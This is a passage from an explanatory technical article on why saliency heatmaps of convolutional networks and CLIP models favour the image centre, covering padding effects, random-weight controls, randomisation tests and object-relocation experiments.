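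|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No frame | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Zero | Zeros | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reflect | Mirror image without the outermost pixels | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Symmetric | Mirror image with the outermost pixels | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Replicate | Copies of the outermost pixels | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Circular | Pixels from the opposite edge | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Reflect padding looks the same as zero padding in this table, but it moves routes inward instead of removing them. The padding copies the second row of pixels, not the first, so pixels in the second row have 12 routes, and the pixel diagonally inside each corner has 16. A map of the route counts has a dark rim with a bright line just inside it.

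Replicate padding gives every pixel the same number of routes only if the frame is one pixel wide. With a 5-by-5 filter, the frame is two pixels wide and repeats the outermost pixels twice, which gives a corner pixel 36 routes and an interior pixel 25. A network with large filters and replicate padding could therefore favour the border.

Pixels with the same number of routes can still differ in influence. With symmetric padding, the corner pixel has nine routes, but they use only four of the filter's nine cells: one cell four times, two cells twice each and one cell once. If the important weights are in the other five cells, the corner pixel still has little influence. Circular padding uses each cell exactly once for every pixel, so it is the only option in the table that treats all pixels alike. However, it places unrelated parts of the picture, such as the sky and the ground, next to each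 other.

Zero padding remains the default partly because it is fast. Gavrikov and Keuper found that a small convolution was about 35% slower with reflect or replicate padding than with zero padding, and took more than twice as long with circular padding. They also trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times with each type of padding. With 3-by-3 filters, the average accuracy was 90.26% for zero padding and between 90.10% and 90.15% for the others.

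The objects in CIFAR-10 are well centred, so the accuracies could be this similar even if padding has an effect at the border. Padding matters more for finding small objects near the edge. In *Mind the Pad*, retraining a traffic light detector with symmetric instead of zero padding raised its average precision from 49.6% to 57% (counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half).

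### Why 224 pixels is an awkward size

Zero padding can also treat the four sides differently. A ResNet halves its feature maps with layers that move the filter two pixels at a time. Suppose such a layer has a 3-by-3 filter and an input 112 pixels wide, with one column of zeros on each side. The filter starts on the left-hand zeros, but its last step ends on the last real column, so it never reaches the zeros on the right.

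This happens whenever the input to the layer has an even width. An image 224 pixels wide shrinks to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, so all five downsampling layers of a ResNet use padding only at the top and left. An image 225 pixels wide shrinks to 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, and every layer uses the padding equally on all sides. In general, the padding is symmetric at all five layers only if the image width is one more than a multiple of 32.

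Uneven padding shifts the map of path counts. When ResNet-50's input is 256 pixels instead of 257, pixels on the right and at the bottom have fewer routes than those on the left and at the top.

Uneven padding also affects what the network learns, because during training zeros fall under the top and left of the filters more often than under the bottom and right. *Mind the Pad* averaged the filters in each layer of several ResNets and found clear asymmetries around the downsampling layers. Retraining with 225-pixel inputs, which had one extra row and column but no new image content, removed most of the asymmetry and raised the accuracy of all five networks tested by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

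Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, tested another remedy, partial convolution, on a segmentation network built on ResNet-50. Partial convolution treats the padding around the image as missing data and rescales the sum over the remaining pixels. Retraining the network with it raised the share of pixels that kept their label when the photograph was mirrored from 91.4% to 93.6%. The original network had also been trained on mirrored photographs, but this had not removed the asymmetry.

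The best size depends on the architecture. VGG networks shrink their feature maps with 2-by-2 pooling and no padding, so 224 suits them. At 225, the first pooling layer would drop the last row and column. Changing the size only when drawing heatmaps is risky, since networks can overfit to their input size and lose accuracy at unfavourable ones, as Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues report in *Mind the Pool*.

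If a ResNet's average heatmap is darker on the right and at the bottom, and mirroring the photographs horizontally and vertically does not move the dark sides, uneven padding is a plausible cause.

Downsampling also creates a finer checkerboard pattern. When a 3-by-3 filter moves two pixels at a time, it covers some pixels once and others two or four times. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in the average gradients of trained ResNets, even for the final output. It covers the whole image, so it hardly changes the border ratio, but a reader may mistake it for detail in the photograph.

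### What path counts leave out

A path count treats every route as equally strong, but the weights in a trained network differ in size and sign, and a ReLU can block a route for one image but not for another.

A pixel with fewer routes can even have more influence. In a row of pixels passed through one zero-padded layer with the weights −1, 3 and −1, an interior pixel adds −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 times its value to the sum of the outputs. An edge pixel has only two of the three routes because it lacks one of the negative ones, so it adds 3 − 1 = 2 times its value, twice as much as an interior pixel.

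Trained networks also contain filters that respond to the padding itself. Garcia-Gasulla (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, searched several popular pretrained models for them and found dozens to hundreds in each. The outputs of these filters indicate where the border is, and later layers could use this information to strengthen or discount the evidence there.

There is some evidence that zero padding weakens the border in practice. *AdaSpot* (2026) describes a system for spotting events in sports video that uses a saliency map to choose which part of each frame to examine closely. With zero padding, the map was weaker near the borders, and the system avoided choosing regions there even when they contained the ball. With replicate padding, the problem did not appear in any run. Only the padding differed, so this is good evidence that padding caused the bias in this system, though the system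 is not an ordinary image classifier.

The traffic light detector fails in a way that path counts would not predict. It gave a clearly visible traffic light a score of only 7% when the light fell within a certain band near the top of the image. Moving the scene up or down restored the score, even though a light closer to the edge has fewer routes to the output. *Mind the Pad* traces the band to distortions in the feature maps, which are caused by the padding zeros and spread inwards from layer to layer.

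Random weights are closer to those of a real network than weights of one. Luo and colleagues show that if the weights are independent and average zero, the variance of the gradient follows the same sums as the path counts. Their calculation starts from one output unit, but it also works from all of them at once. The typical size of the gradient is the square root of its variance, so after three layers a corner pixel's gradient is about 48% of an interior pixel's, rather than 23%. For VGG-16, taking the square root raises the border ratio from about 0.55 to about 0.73.

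This calculation is only an approximation because it treats the ReLUs as independent of the weights and ignores the biases. An untrained copy of the network includes the biases and the ReLUs' dependence on the weights, and its heatmaps show how much central bias the architecture produces before training.

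## Comparing the trained network with an untrained one

Path counts predict how an architecture treats the border under simplified assumptions, and running the same architecture with random weights tests that prediction. An untrained network has learned nothing about dogs or ships, so any central bias in its average heatmap must come from the architecture, the attribution method or the input images. This random-weight control has five steps:

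1. Copy the architecture, including its padding, input size and preprocessing, and draw new weights from the distribution used at the start of training.
2. Compute heatmaps for the same photographs as before, with the same attribution method and settings.
3. Compute heatmaps for images of random noise, in which every pixel follows the same distribution.
4. Repeat both with many random seeds and average the normalised maps.
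5. Compare the average maps and their border ratios with those of the trained network.

The values must be non-negative before averaging, because random weights are positive as often as negative and signed gradients would average to about zero at every pixel, whatever the architecture. The choice of class doesn't matter, because an untrained network's output units are interchangeable. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations with averages collected during training. In an untrained copy these averages are only default values, so they need to be set first by running a few batches of images through the network.

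Using more photographs does not remove the need for more random seeds, because a chance pattern in one set of weights affects the heatmap of every photograph. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, by Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, measures how much the seed still affects heatmaps after training. They trained 30 ResNet-18 networks on ten ImageNet classes, all with a validation accuracy between 87% and 90%, and computed gradient maps for the same images. The variation between the networks was about 70% larger than their average map, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59. For a photograph of a golf ball, the areas highlighted for different networks barely overlapped.

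Averaging over n networks reduces this noise by a factor of √n, so 30 networks would raise the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.59 to about 3.2. Untrained networks may need more or fewer, so a simple rule is to add seeds until the border ratio stops changing. Woerl and colleagues point out that averaging over seeds does not remove the influence of the architecture. This was a limitation for them, but it suits this comparison because we want to measure that influence.

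### What the border ratios would mean

The following border ratios are invented, but each row is a plausible result:

| Untrained, noise | Untrained, photographs | Trained, photographs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | The bias appeared during training. |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | The architecture alone can produce a bias about this strong. |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.25 | The architecture produces a mild bias, and the trained network has a stronger one. |
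| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | The content of the photographs darkens the border even without learning. |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Training has largely removed the architecture's bias. |

In the first row, the network may have learned to prefer the centre, or it may be responding to objects that usually appear there. The fourth row could occur with gradient times input if the photographs have dark edges, because that method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. For VGG-16, the path counts predict a result like the third row, with a border ratio of about 0.73 in the untrained copy's gradient maps.

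These ratios don't show how much of the trained network's bias comes from training. If the untrained copy has a ratio of 0.3 and the trained network 0.25, training may have erased the original pattern and produced a similar one for another reason, such as centred objects. The second row shows only that a dark border isn't evidence of learning in this network. Another test is to shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys the learned patterns. If the shuffled network has a much lower border ratio than the untrained one, the sizes of the trained weights contribute to the bias.

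### Central heatmaps from random networks

*When Random Saliency Looks Trained* (ICML 2026) studies this kind of control and traces the central bias of random networks to zero padding and the growth of receptive fields. Its evidence comes from ablations, experiments that change or remove components of a network. The bias was largely absent from vision transformers and from multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of dense layers.

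The result for multilayer perceptrons is the one expected from symmetry. Before training, the weights of a corner pixel and a central pixel come from the same distribution. If the input is noise, swapping the two pixels makes no difference on average, so the expected border ratio is exactly 1. A vision transformer cuts the image into non-overlapping patches, applies the same weights to each, and exchanges information between all patches from the first layer on. No patch has an advantage before training, so the transformer's average heatmap should be flat too.

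These architectures are therefore a useful check on the attribution method. If a method gives flat maps for an untrained transformer and dark borders for an untrained convolutional network, the method alone does not explain the difference. However, a map that is flat before training may not stay flat afterwards. CLIP models, many of which are vision transformers, have a central bias.

In the padding ablation, circular padding is the best replacement for the zeros when the network is untrained and the input is noise, because it treats all positions alike, apart from the fine pattern that downsampling leaves. The border ratio should then be close to 1, however large the receptive fields are. Removing the padding altogether would make the path counts at the border even lower.

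*When Random Saliency Looks Trained* also introduces a corner-shift benchmark and a Center-Shift Index, which measure how the importance in a heatmap shifts when an object moves. Training partly shifted the importance towards the object, while the maps of the random networks still depended mostly on the architecture. This comparison can distinguish between two networks whose average maps are equally central. The untrained network is still needed as a reference, because an object can attract some attribution without training, for example if it is brighter than the background and the method multiplies by the pixel values.

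### Similar maps and the randomisation test

The central bias of random networks complicates a well-known test of attribution methods. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) asked whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels. *Saliency Maps* describes both as negative controls, because they deliberately contain no signal. If a map barely changes when the weights become random, it cannot reveal much about what the network learned.

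One usual measure of similarity is the rank correlation between the pixels of the two maps. As in the comparison with object-position maps, a shared bright centre is enough to raise this correlation. Suppose that half of the variance between pixels in each map comes from a central pattern common to both, and the other half is unrelated between the maps. The correlation is then 0.5, although the maps have nothing in common except higher importance at the centre.

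Subtracting the average map removes this shared part. For each photograph i, we take the normalised heatmap H_i and subtract the average over the other n − 1 photographs:

D_i = H_i − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_(j≠i) H_j

We compute D_i separately for the trained and the randomised network, subtracting each network's own average, and then correlate the two versions. In the example above, the correlation drops from 0.5 to about zero. The subtraction has to come before the pixels are ranked and, if the test uses absolute values, after those are taken.

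We can also correlate each unaltered map from the trained network with the randomised network's map for a different photograph. Suppose the correlation is 0.50 when both maps are for the same photograph. If it is still 0.45 when they are for different photographs, almost all of the similarity comes from a pattern that every photograph shares. If it drops to 0.10, most of the similarity comes from the individual photograph.

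Like the corrections from gaze research, the subtraction removes part of a correct heatmap if the objects really are in the middle. Any remaining similarity between the trained and random maps may also have a cause other than learning. In an MNIST image whose black background pixels are zero, gradient times input is zero outside the digit for every network, so both maps have the shape of the digit. Repeating the comparison on noise images removes these shared outlines.

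A low correlation is also hard to interpret without a reference value. If the variation that Woerl and colleagues measured is independent between networks, the gradient maps of two equally well-trained networks have an expected similarity of about 0.59² / (1 + 0.59²) = 0.26. A correlation of 0.2 between a trained and a random network would then be little evidence that the map reflects learning. Studies should therefore also report the correlation between two trained networks with different seeds.

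*Playing the Network Backward* ran the layer-by-layer test in 2026. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, one form of relevance propagation had the highest rank correlation of all the methods, 0.454, between its original maps and those produced after all the weights were randomized. On VGG-16, another form of relevance propagation had a correlation of 0.341.

A shared central bias could explain part of the similarity on VGG-16. It is less likely to explain the similarity on the transformer, since untrained transformers largely lack this bias. That similarity could instead come from the photograph itself or from the grid of patches, which leaves visible traces in some transformer heatmaps.

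*Playing the Network Backward* also compares the calculations behind the maps. It treats attribution as a random walk from the output back through the network and uses the Hellinger distance to measure how much the path probabilities differ between two networks. This distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks have no path in common. After the weights were randomized, the distance from the original network was about as large as between two completely random networks, even where the heatmaps still looked similar. For individual images, the distance was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps (absolute rank correlation of at most 0.19).

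Similar heatmaps therefore don't imply similar calculations. But a large distance between the trained and untrained networks doesn't show that the difference was learned. Two networks trained from different seeds would probably also be far apart, even if they had learned the same things, because their units aren't numbered in the same order.

### How padding tells a network where the middle is

A flat average heatmap from the untrained copy does not fully rule out the architecture as a cause of the central bias. Zero padding can also give a network information about position, which the network may learn to use during training.

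In *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention*, Palazzi, Abati and colleagues (2017) trained convolutional networks to draw a white square of 4 by 4 cells in the middle of a black 32-by-32 map. The 128-by-128 input images were either uniform or pure noise, so they contained no clue to where the square should be. All the networks learned to produce a bright area in the centre, and those with larger receptive fields drew it more precisely.

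The network can infer position from the padding. If a unit's receptive field lies entirely inside a uniform image, the unit receives the same values at every position. Near the border, the receptive field also includes padding zeros, so the network can learn to switch the unit off there. For the network to draw the square exactly, the receptive field of every unit outside the square must reach the padding. The edge of the square is 14 cells from the border of the map, and each cell corresponds to 4 input pixels, so the receptive field must be at least 2 × 14 × 4 = 112 pixels wide.

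A black frame in the photograph is a less reliable signal than the padding. Szabó and Horváth point out that the padding is zero in every layer, while the values from a black image region can change from one layer to the next.

Random cropping prevented the networks from learning the square. Palazzi and colleagues cropped the input and the target map together, so the square's distance from the padding changed each time. They found a related effect in their full model, which predicts where drivers look. When they trained it only on central crops, its error was 28% higher than with random crops on ordinary video clips, and more than three times as high on clips shifted sideways by 800 pixels.

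An image classifier never has to draw a central square, so this experiment shows only that padding makes a learned central bias possible. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, tested whether ordinary classifiers contain information about position. They froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained a single small convolutional layer to turn their features into a fixed map, such as a brightness ramp from left to right or a Gaussian blob in the middle. These are the rank correlations between the predicted and the correct map:

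| Features from | Ramp | Central blob |
|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16 with its padding removed | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

VGG-16 still scored 0.84 on the central blob when the image was black, so the information does not depend on the image's content. It was also easier to extract from later layers. For the ramp, the correlation rose from 0.10 with features from the first block of VGG-16 to 0.66 with those from the last.

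Removing the padding from a trained network also disturbs its other features, so the third row may exaggerate the role of padding. Islam and colleagues therefore trained a small five-layer network from scratch with each type of padding. For the central blob, the correlation was 0.59 with zero padding, 0.46 with circular padding, 0.41 with reflect padding and 0.40 with replicate padding.

The network without padding scored 0.43, so padding is not the only source of this information. Some of it may come from the photographs, whose subjects tend to be near the center. Islam and colleagues suggest that circular padding came second because it creates a seam between opposite edges. Circular padding is therefore a less neutral control for a trained network on photographs than for an untrained one on noise.

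Position information can also help a classifier. Islam and colleagues placed small CIFAR-10 images at random positions on a large white canvas and trained a ResNet-18 to classify them. With 13 by 13 possible positions, the network scored 79.7% with zero padding and 24.9% without padding. With 3 by 3 positions, the scores were almost the same (82.4% and 82.1%). Removing the padding to avoid central bias can therefore hurt a classifier more than it helps.

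### Whether classifiers use the information

Garcia-Gasulla's work on padding-aware neurons, which are filters that respond to the padding, gives some evidence that classifiers use information from the padding. To find these filters and separate them from ordinary edge detectors, Garcia-Gasulla compared each filter's responses along the four borders with its strongest and weakest responses elsewhere. Excluding 1-by-1 filters, padding-aware neurons made up 2.0% of the filters in ResNet-50 (81 filters), 2.7% in MobileNetV3 and 1.7% in GoogLeNet.

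Garcia-Gasulla then switched only the 81 padding-aware filters in ResNet-50 from zero to reflect padding, without retraining. As a control, he made the same change to 81 other filters from the same layers. Changing the padding-aware filters affected the average probability of every class, while changing the control filters affected only a few classes. "Drum" lost about 9% of its average probability and "cheetah" gained about 10%. Most of the classes that gained were animals, so the network had been using the padding as weak evidence against them. This may be because photographs of animals are better framed, with the important features far from the edge.

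The effect on classifications was small, however. Only 67 of the 5,000 validation photographs whose outputs changed most received a different class. A heatmap also has no pixels for the padding, so it cannot show this evidence at its source.

The sports video system AdaSpot shows that the effect can depend on the training run. Its map averages the final feature maps over all channels, so it shows how active the network is at each position, not how much the position contributes to a class. Average precision at the strictest timing tolerance was 72.2% for tennis and 51.0% for football with zero padding, and 73.3% and 53.0% with replicate padding, which removed the weak responses near the borders. These figures are averages over three runs.

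The central bias was most pronounced on the tennis videos and appeared in only some of the runs with zero padding. Those runs all had the same architecture, so the random initial weights or the course of training must have influenced whether the bias developed. An average over untrained copies could not have predicted which runs would have it. If a classifier will be trained several times, the border ratio is worth measuring in each trained network.

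### When padding brightens the border

Padding doesn't always darken the border. According to *Mind the Pad*, it can raise the activation at some positions and lower it at others.

A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1, which detects places where a row of pixels becomes brighter from left to right, can produce a bright line at the image border. In a uniform row of ones, its output is −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 in the interior. At the left edge, the −1 falls on a padding zero, so the output is 1. At the right edge, the output is −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. The feature map of a uniform image therefore has a bright line on the left and is zero everywhere else. This line brightens the left edge of the class activation map if the class gives the feature map a positive weight, and darkens it if the weight is negative.

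Similar lines appear in real networks. *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks* fed an all-zero image to DeepLab-V3, a network that labels every pixel of an image. Most feature maps in one of its layers were constant, but several contained multiple lines, which also appeared with natural images. Garcia-Gasulla shows a ResNet-50 filter that responds most strongly along the left and right borders, and another that responds particularly strongly at the corners. Both patterns disappeared with reflect padding.

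The lines are not always exactly on the border. Another ResNet-50 filter responds in the second row from the top, where its 3-by-3 window no longer touches the padding, so information about the padding must reach it from an earlier layer. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also reports boundary effects from padding in concept localisation maps, which locate the evidence for a concept rather than a class.

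One can find such artefacts by feeding the network a uniform grey image and looking for lines in the heatmap or the feature maps. An all-black image may not work for an untrained copy, because if black is encoded as zero and the biases start at zero, every activation stays at zero and no pattern can appear. *Mind the Pad* found that the lines differ between the four sides, so each side needs its own check.

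A thin bright line along the image's edge can mask a central bias by raising the border ratio. Suppose the outermost two pixels of a 224-pixel image receive five times the average attribution, and the rest of the border band receives a quarter of the average. The two-pixel frame covers 3.5% of the image but receives 18% of the attribution, which raises the border ratio from 0.25 to about 0.72. Plotting the average attribution against the distance from each edge shows both the line and the dark area inside it.

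## Moving the object and watching whether the heatmap follows

A relocation test isolates the effect of position by placing the same object at several places in the image. It has four steps:

1. Choose an object that the network classifies correctly in the middle of the image. Place it there, in the four corners and at the middle of each side.
2. Keep its size constant and all of it inside the network's input.
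3. Record the class score at each position, before the softmax.
4. Compute a heatmap for the object's class at each position and record the share of the attribution that lies on the object.

The heatmap must be for the same class each time, even if the network's prediction changes. In an example from *Corner Cases*, a ConvNeXt network recognised a tench, a freshwater fish, in the centre of the image but classified the image as "zucchini" when the fish was off-centre. A heatmap for "zucchini" would not show whether the evidence for "tench" had moved with the fish.

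A centre-only map is again a useful reference. Suppose the object is a square a fifth as wide as the image, covering 4% of its area. The Gaussian with σ at 22% of the image width places 12.9% of its total on the object when the object is in the centre and 0.6% when it is in a corner. A heatmap that follows the object should place roughly the same share on it in both positions.

### What the four outcomes mean

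| Attribution on the object | Class score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Holds | The network uses the object at the border too. |
| Stays high | Falls | The object is still the main evidence, but it contributes less. |
| Falls | Holds | The network recognises the class from something else, or the heatmap misses the object. |
| Falls | Falls | The network makes little use of the object at the border. |

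In the first case, a dark border in the average heatmap probably comes from where objects usually are in the photographs.

The second case is easy to overlook because normalising a heatmap removes the total. If integrated gradients assigns the object 8 of 10 points of class score when it is in the centre and 4 of 5 when it is in the corner, the object's share is 80% both times, but its contribution has halved. For methods whose values add up to the score, the raw sum on the object is therefore worth recording as well.

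Removing the object and running the network again distinguishes the two explanations in the third row. If the score stays about the same, the network was using the background, and if it drops, the heatmap left out evidence the network used.

### Three ways to move an object

The first way is to leave the object where it is in a large photograph and move the crop window around it. Wloka and Tsotsos (2020) chose this method in *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks* because moving an object within a scene can also change how the network responds to the other objects there.

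The second way to move the object is to cut it out and paste it onto a background. Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, pasted objects onto plain white so that every image had exactly the same content. Moving the crop instead would have changed which part of the scene was visible.

The third is to shift the whole photograph and wrap it around at the edges.

| Method | Artefact | Control |
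|---|---|---|
| Moving crop window | Other parts of the scene enter and leave the view. | Average over many scenes. |
| Pasting | The outline and lighting may look unnatural. | Paste the object in the centre too. |
| Wrap-around shift | A seam crosses the picture and may cut through other objects. | Use a small shift that creates a seam but keeps the object near the middle. |

Pasting an object can also bring along part of its old background. *Corner Cases* pastes everything inside the object's bounding box, so a rectangle of the original scene surrounds each object.

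One position per corner is not enough, whatever the method. When Lee and colleagues moved objects one pixel at a time, they found a clear grid pattern caused by downsampling. Averaging over several neighbouring positions reduces this effect.

### Digits and photographs at the boundary

Szabó and Horváth placed each handwritten digit in the middle of a large photograph and cropped a region of 168 by 128 pixels around it, always with the whole digit in view. They trained U-Nets, convolutional networks that label every pixel, to mark and identify the digit. Five networks were trained with digits only in the central 30% of the width and height, and five others with digits only outside the central 70%.

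The loss of the centrally trained networks rose from about 0.0004 to 6.97, the roughly 16,000-fold increase mentioned earlier (against 1.9-fold in the reverse case). The ratio is so large partly because the initial loss was almost zero. Even a hundredfold increase, to 0.04, would have left most labels correct. But a loss of 6.97 means the networks failed, and if this loss is an average over pixels, the correct label typically received a probability of about e^(−6.97), or 0.1%.

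The problem also affected digits that didn't touch the edge. When the training digits stayed within the central 60% of the width and height, the loss began to rise more than 30% of the way in from the edge.

Circular padding almost eliminated the effect. Even when the networks trained only on digits in the innermost tenth, their loss was 0.0017 in the outermost band, compared with 0.0006 in the middle. Since the crop windows created no seam in the input, this is good evidence that zero padding caused most of the failure in this task.

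Szabó and Horváth also compared gradient maps for central and shifted digits. The maps of networks trained on central digits changed strongly when the digit was near the edge, while those of networks trained on digits at the edge did not. They don't mention realigning the maps before subtracting them, and without this step even a heatmap that follows the digit perfectly would seem to change. But misalignment would have affected both groups of networks, so it cannot explain the difference between them. With circular padding, the large changes disappeared.

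Their 100 ImageNet photographs with wrap-around shifts came from ten classes. The first number in each cell of this table is the accuracy on the ordinary test set, and the second is the accuracy on the shifted photographs, both in percent:

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 70.8 / 7 | 72.1 / 5 | 75.1 / 3 |
| Retrained with large shifts | 66.4 / 62 | 66.8 / 61 | 69.3 / 66 |
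| Trained with circular padding | 70.6 / 66 | 71.8 / 65 | 74.2 / 68 |

The sample is too small to rank the two remedies, since they differ by only two to four photographs. The ten classes may also not represent the other 990.

Circular padding helps both networks in this test because it joins up the seam that a wrap-around shift creates. ResNet-50 also has global average pooling, so its class scores barely change when the photograph shifts by a multiple of 32 pixels, whatever the network has learned. Its 65% is therefore probably close to what it would score on the same 100 photographs before the shift, and doesn't show how well it handles an object next to a real image edge. VGG-16, which scored 66%, has dense layers after its convolutions, so the shift can change its class scores.

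Shifts that don't target the boundary reduce performance much less. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, tested a version of VGG-16 on 10,000 photographs from 160 ImageNet classes. They tiled each photograph and moved a window across the tiles by up to 50 pixels, equivalent to a wrap-around shift. The average relative loss of performance was 0.09, and replacing the dense layers with global average pooling reduced it to 0.05. These results are consistent with Szabó and Horváth's for smaller shifts.

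### Smaller drops with intact scenes

Wloka and Tsotsos found a much milder effect with Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects. They inserted 284 objects into 34 large photographs at plausible places, such as birds in the sky, which gave 3,980 object-background combinations. They then moved an 800-by-800-pixel window so that the object was between 0 and 350 pixels from the window's edges. At a distance of 0, the object touched the edge but was whole.

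The effect depended on the object's size:

- For objects 40 pixels long, the share that the network detected under any label was about 10 to 15 percentage points lower near the edge. The deficit reached 75 pixels into the image, an outer band that covers more than a third of its area.
- For objects 64 pixels long, the drop was 7 to 10 points at the very edge, away from the corners, and about 3 points over the wider band.
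- For objects 96 pixels long, it was 2 to 3 points along the edge and about 6 in the corners.
- For objects 144 pixels long, it was less than 2 points even in the corners, although detections with the correct label fell by 3 to 5 points there.

Larger objects are probably affected less because more of their pixels lie away from the edge. Results did not differ significantly between left and right or between top and bottom. Since 800 is a multiple of 32, a ResNet's uneven padding would affect the sides differently, but any such effect was too small to detect here.

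Szabó and Horváth tested a Mask R-CNN too, but with wrap-around shifts, and its average precision for bounding boxes fell from 33.6% to 15.6%. The two studies use different measures, so the drops are not directly comparable. The shifts may also have exaggerated the effect. Each shift moved one randomly chosen object to the boundary of a COCO photograph but could cut other objects in two, and the average precision includes those objects as well.

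*Corner Cases* separates position from size for image classifiers. Its authors pasted each object in the centre or the top right corner of a 224-pixel image, either on its original background with the object removed and the gap filled in, or on a random one. These are the accuracies in the centre and in the corner, in percent:

| | 56-pixel object, original background | 112-pixel object, random background |
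|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 38.6 / 32.5 | 46.6 / 46.6 |
| ResNet-50, strong augmentation | 49.1 / 38.5 | 45.1 / 36.4 |
| Vision transformer | 44.8 / 39.4 | 46.4 / 47.9 |

For the ResNet-50 without augmentation, moving the larger object into the corner made no difference, but halving its side length on a random background reduced accuracy in the centre from 46.6% to 8.7%. If object size varies in a relocation test, researchers could therefore easily mistake an effect of size for one of position.

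The two ResNet-50 networks have the same architecture, but only the one trained with strong augmentation (which altered, mixed and partly erased the training images) lost accuracy when the larger object moved to the corner. Zero padding alone therefore cannot explain the loss, and the training must also matter.

### Position in the features, and birds cut by the frame

An object's position can change a network's output without changing its answer. Lee and colleagues pasted 200 objects onto white images of 224 by 224 pixels, at every position where the object fitted. An object 75 pixels wide and 75 pixels high has 150 × 150 = 22,500 such positions. They compared the outputs of the networks' last layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional.

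For the smaller objects, ResNet-50's outputs had an average similarity of 0.949 to its output for the object in the centre and 0.921 to its output for the object in the top left corner. This difference doesn't show a preference for the centre, because the centre is nearer than a corner to most other positions. However, a linear classifier using ResNet-50's class scores predicted whether a larger, 125-pixel object was in the left or right half of the image with 99.2% accuracy, and whether it was in the top or bottom half with 88.9% accuracy.

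ResNet-50 uses global average pooling, so its class scores could contain this information only because the features changed with position. Anti-aliasing the networks by smoothing their feature maps before downsampling largely removed the grid pattern but not the differences across the whole image. These results show that position affects the output, but not that objects near the border are harder to recognise.

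In *AIM*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) added masks inside a network to select which parts of the feature maps it may use for classification. To check for central bias, they cropped photographs from CUB, the bird dataset, so that the birds were near the edge. Accuracy fell from 87.9% to 77.0% for an ordinary ConvNeXt-tiny and from 88.2% to 79.3% for one with masks. Such a drop is difficult to interpret when part of the bird is missing.

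The masks still selected the birds in the examples shown, so this looks like the second outcome, where the attribution stays on the object but the score falls. But some crops removed large parts of the bird, sometimes leaving little more than its legs. Alshami and colleagues suggest that this could explain the lower accuracy. One could check this by pasting the visible part of each bird into the centre of an image and testing it again. If the accuracy stayed at 77%, the missing parts would be responsible, not the position.

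### Central bias in CLIP

Chew and colleagues found large differences between central and off-centre objects in CLIP models, most of which are vision transformers. CLIP converts an image and a caption into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores how well they match. The main test used 418 photographs of a small object on, under or beside a table or chair. The model chose among four captions: the small object, the furniture, both (the correct answer), and a distractor.

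The photographs with the small object on the furniture counted as central, because the object was usually near the middle. All 17 models did worse on the off-centre ones. The smallest drop was 17.5 percentage points, from 94.2% to 76.7%, for OpenAI's larger CLIP model. The largest was 56 points, from 89.5% to 33.5%.

Leaving out the photographs with an object under the furniture made little difference, so partly hidden objects are unlikely to explain the gap. But the test requires the model to recognise two objects at once, and when the small object is off-centre, the furniture may dominate the image.

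A second test removed this competition. Chew and colleagues placed a single small image from a standard dataset on a textured background, either in the middle cell of a 7-by-7 grid or in one of the outer cells. With the smallest objects, the average accuracy of four models was 25.5% in the centre and 22.1% at the edge, a gap of only 3.4 points. If the models chose between ten classes, guessing would score 10%, and the gap would be about a fifth of the centre accuracy above chance. Even so, most of the difference in the first test probably depends on the presence of a second object.

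Chew and colleagues trace the bias to how the model combines information. A vision transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers called a token, and many CLIP models add a class token. In each layer, attention weights determine how much information the class token takes from each patch and from itself. Its final value becomes the image embedding.

In their examples, the class token attended mostly to the centre in the last layer, while other tokens attended to off-centre objects. They also broke image embeddings down into a weighted sum of concepts. The concept "dog" had a weight of 0.034, among the highest, when a dog was in the centre, but it was no longer among the top concepts when the dog was off-centre. The information therefore seems to be present in the patches but lost before it reaches the embedding. Attention in the last layer is only indirect evidence for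 this. Earlier layers have already mixed information between patches, so a central token can contain information about an object at the edge.

The main remedy sets the class token's attention to itself to zero and rescales the rest:

Ã_j = A_j / Σ_k A_k

Here A_j is its attention to patch j, and the sum covers all patches. On the furniture photographs, this raised the average off-centre accuracy of four models from 41.3% to 50.2%. It also raised their accuracy on central photographs from 77.6% to 82.2%, so the gap narrowed only from 36.3 to 32 points. In the test with single objects, the gap hardly changed.

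The gap narrowed so little because the formula preserves the ratio of central to border attention. Suppose the class token gives 50% of its attention to itself, 40% to central patches and 10% to border patches. After rescaling, the central patches receive 80% and the border patches 20%, which is still a ratio of four to one. The improvement suggests that the class token relied too much on its own earlier content, but it is weak evidence that too much attention to central patches caused the errors.

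Another remedy draws red boxes around objects that a separate detection model found. Across all 17 models, it raised average off-centre accuracy by 7.7 points but lowered accuracy on central photographs by about 7 points, and this drop accounts for nearly half of the reduction in the gap between the two. For single objects, the remedy widened the gap from 3.4 to 4.8 points.

### Why transformers can have flat maps and a central bias

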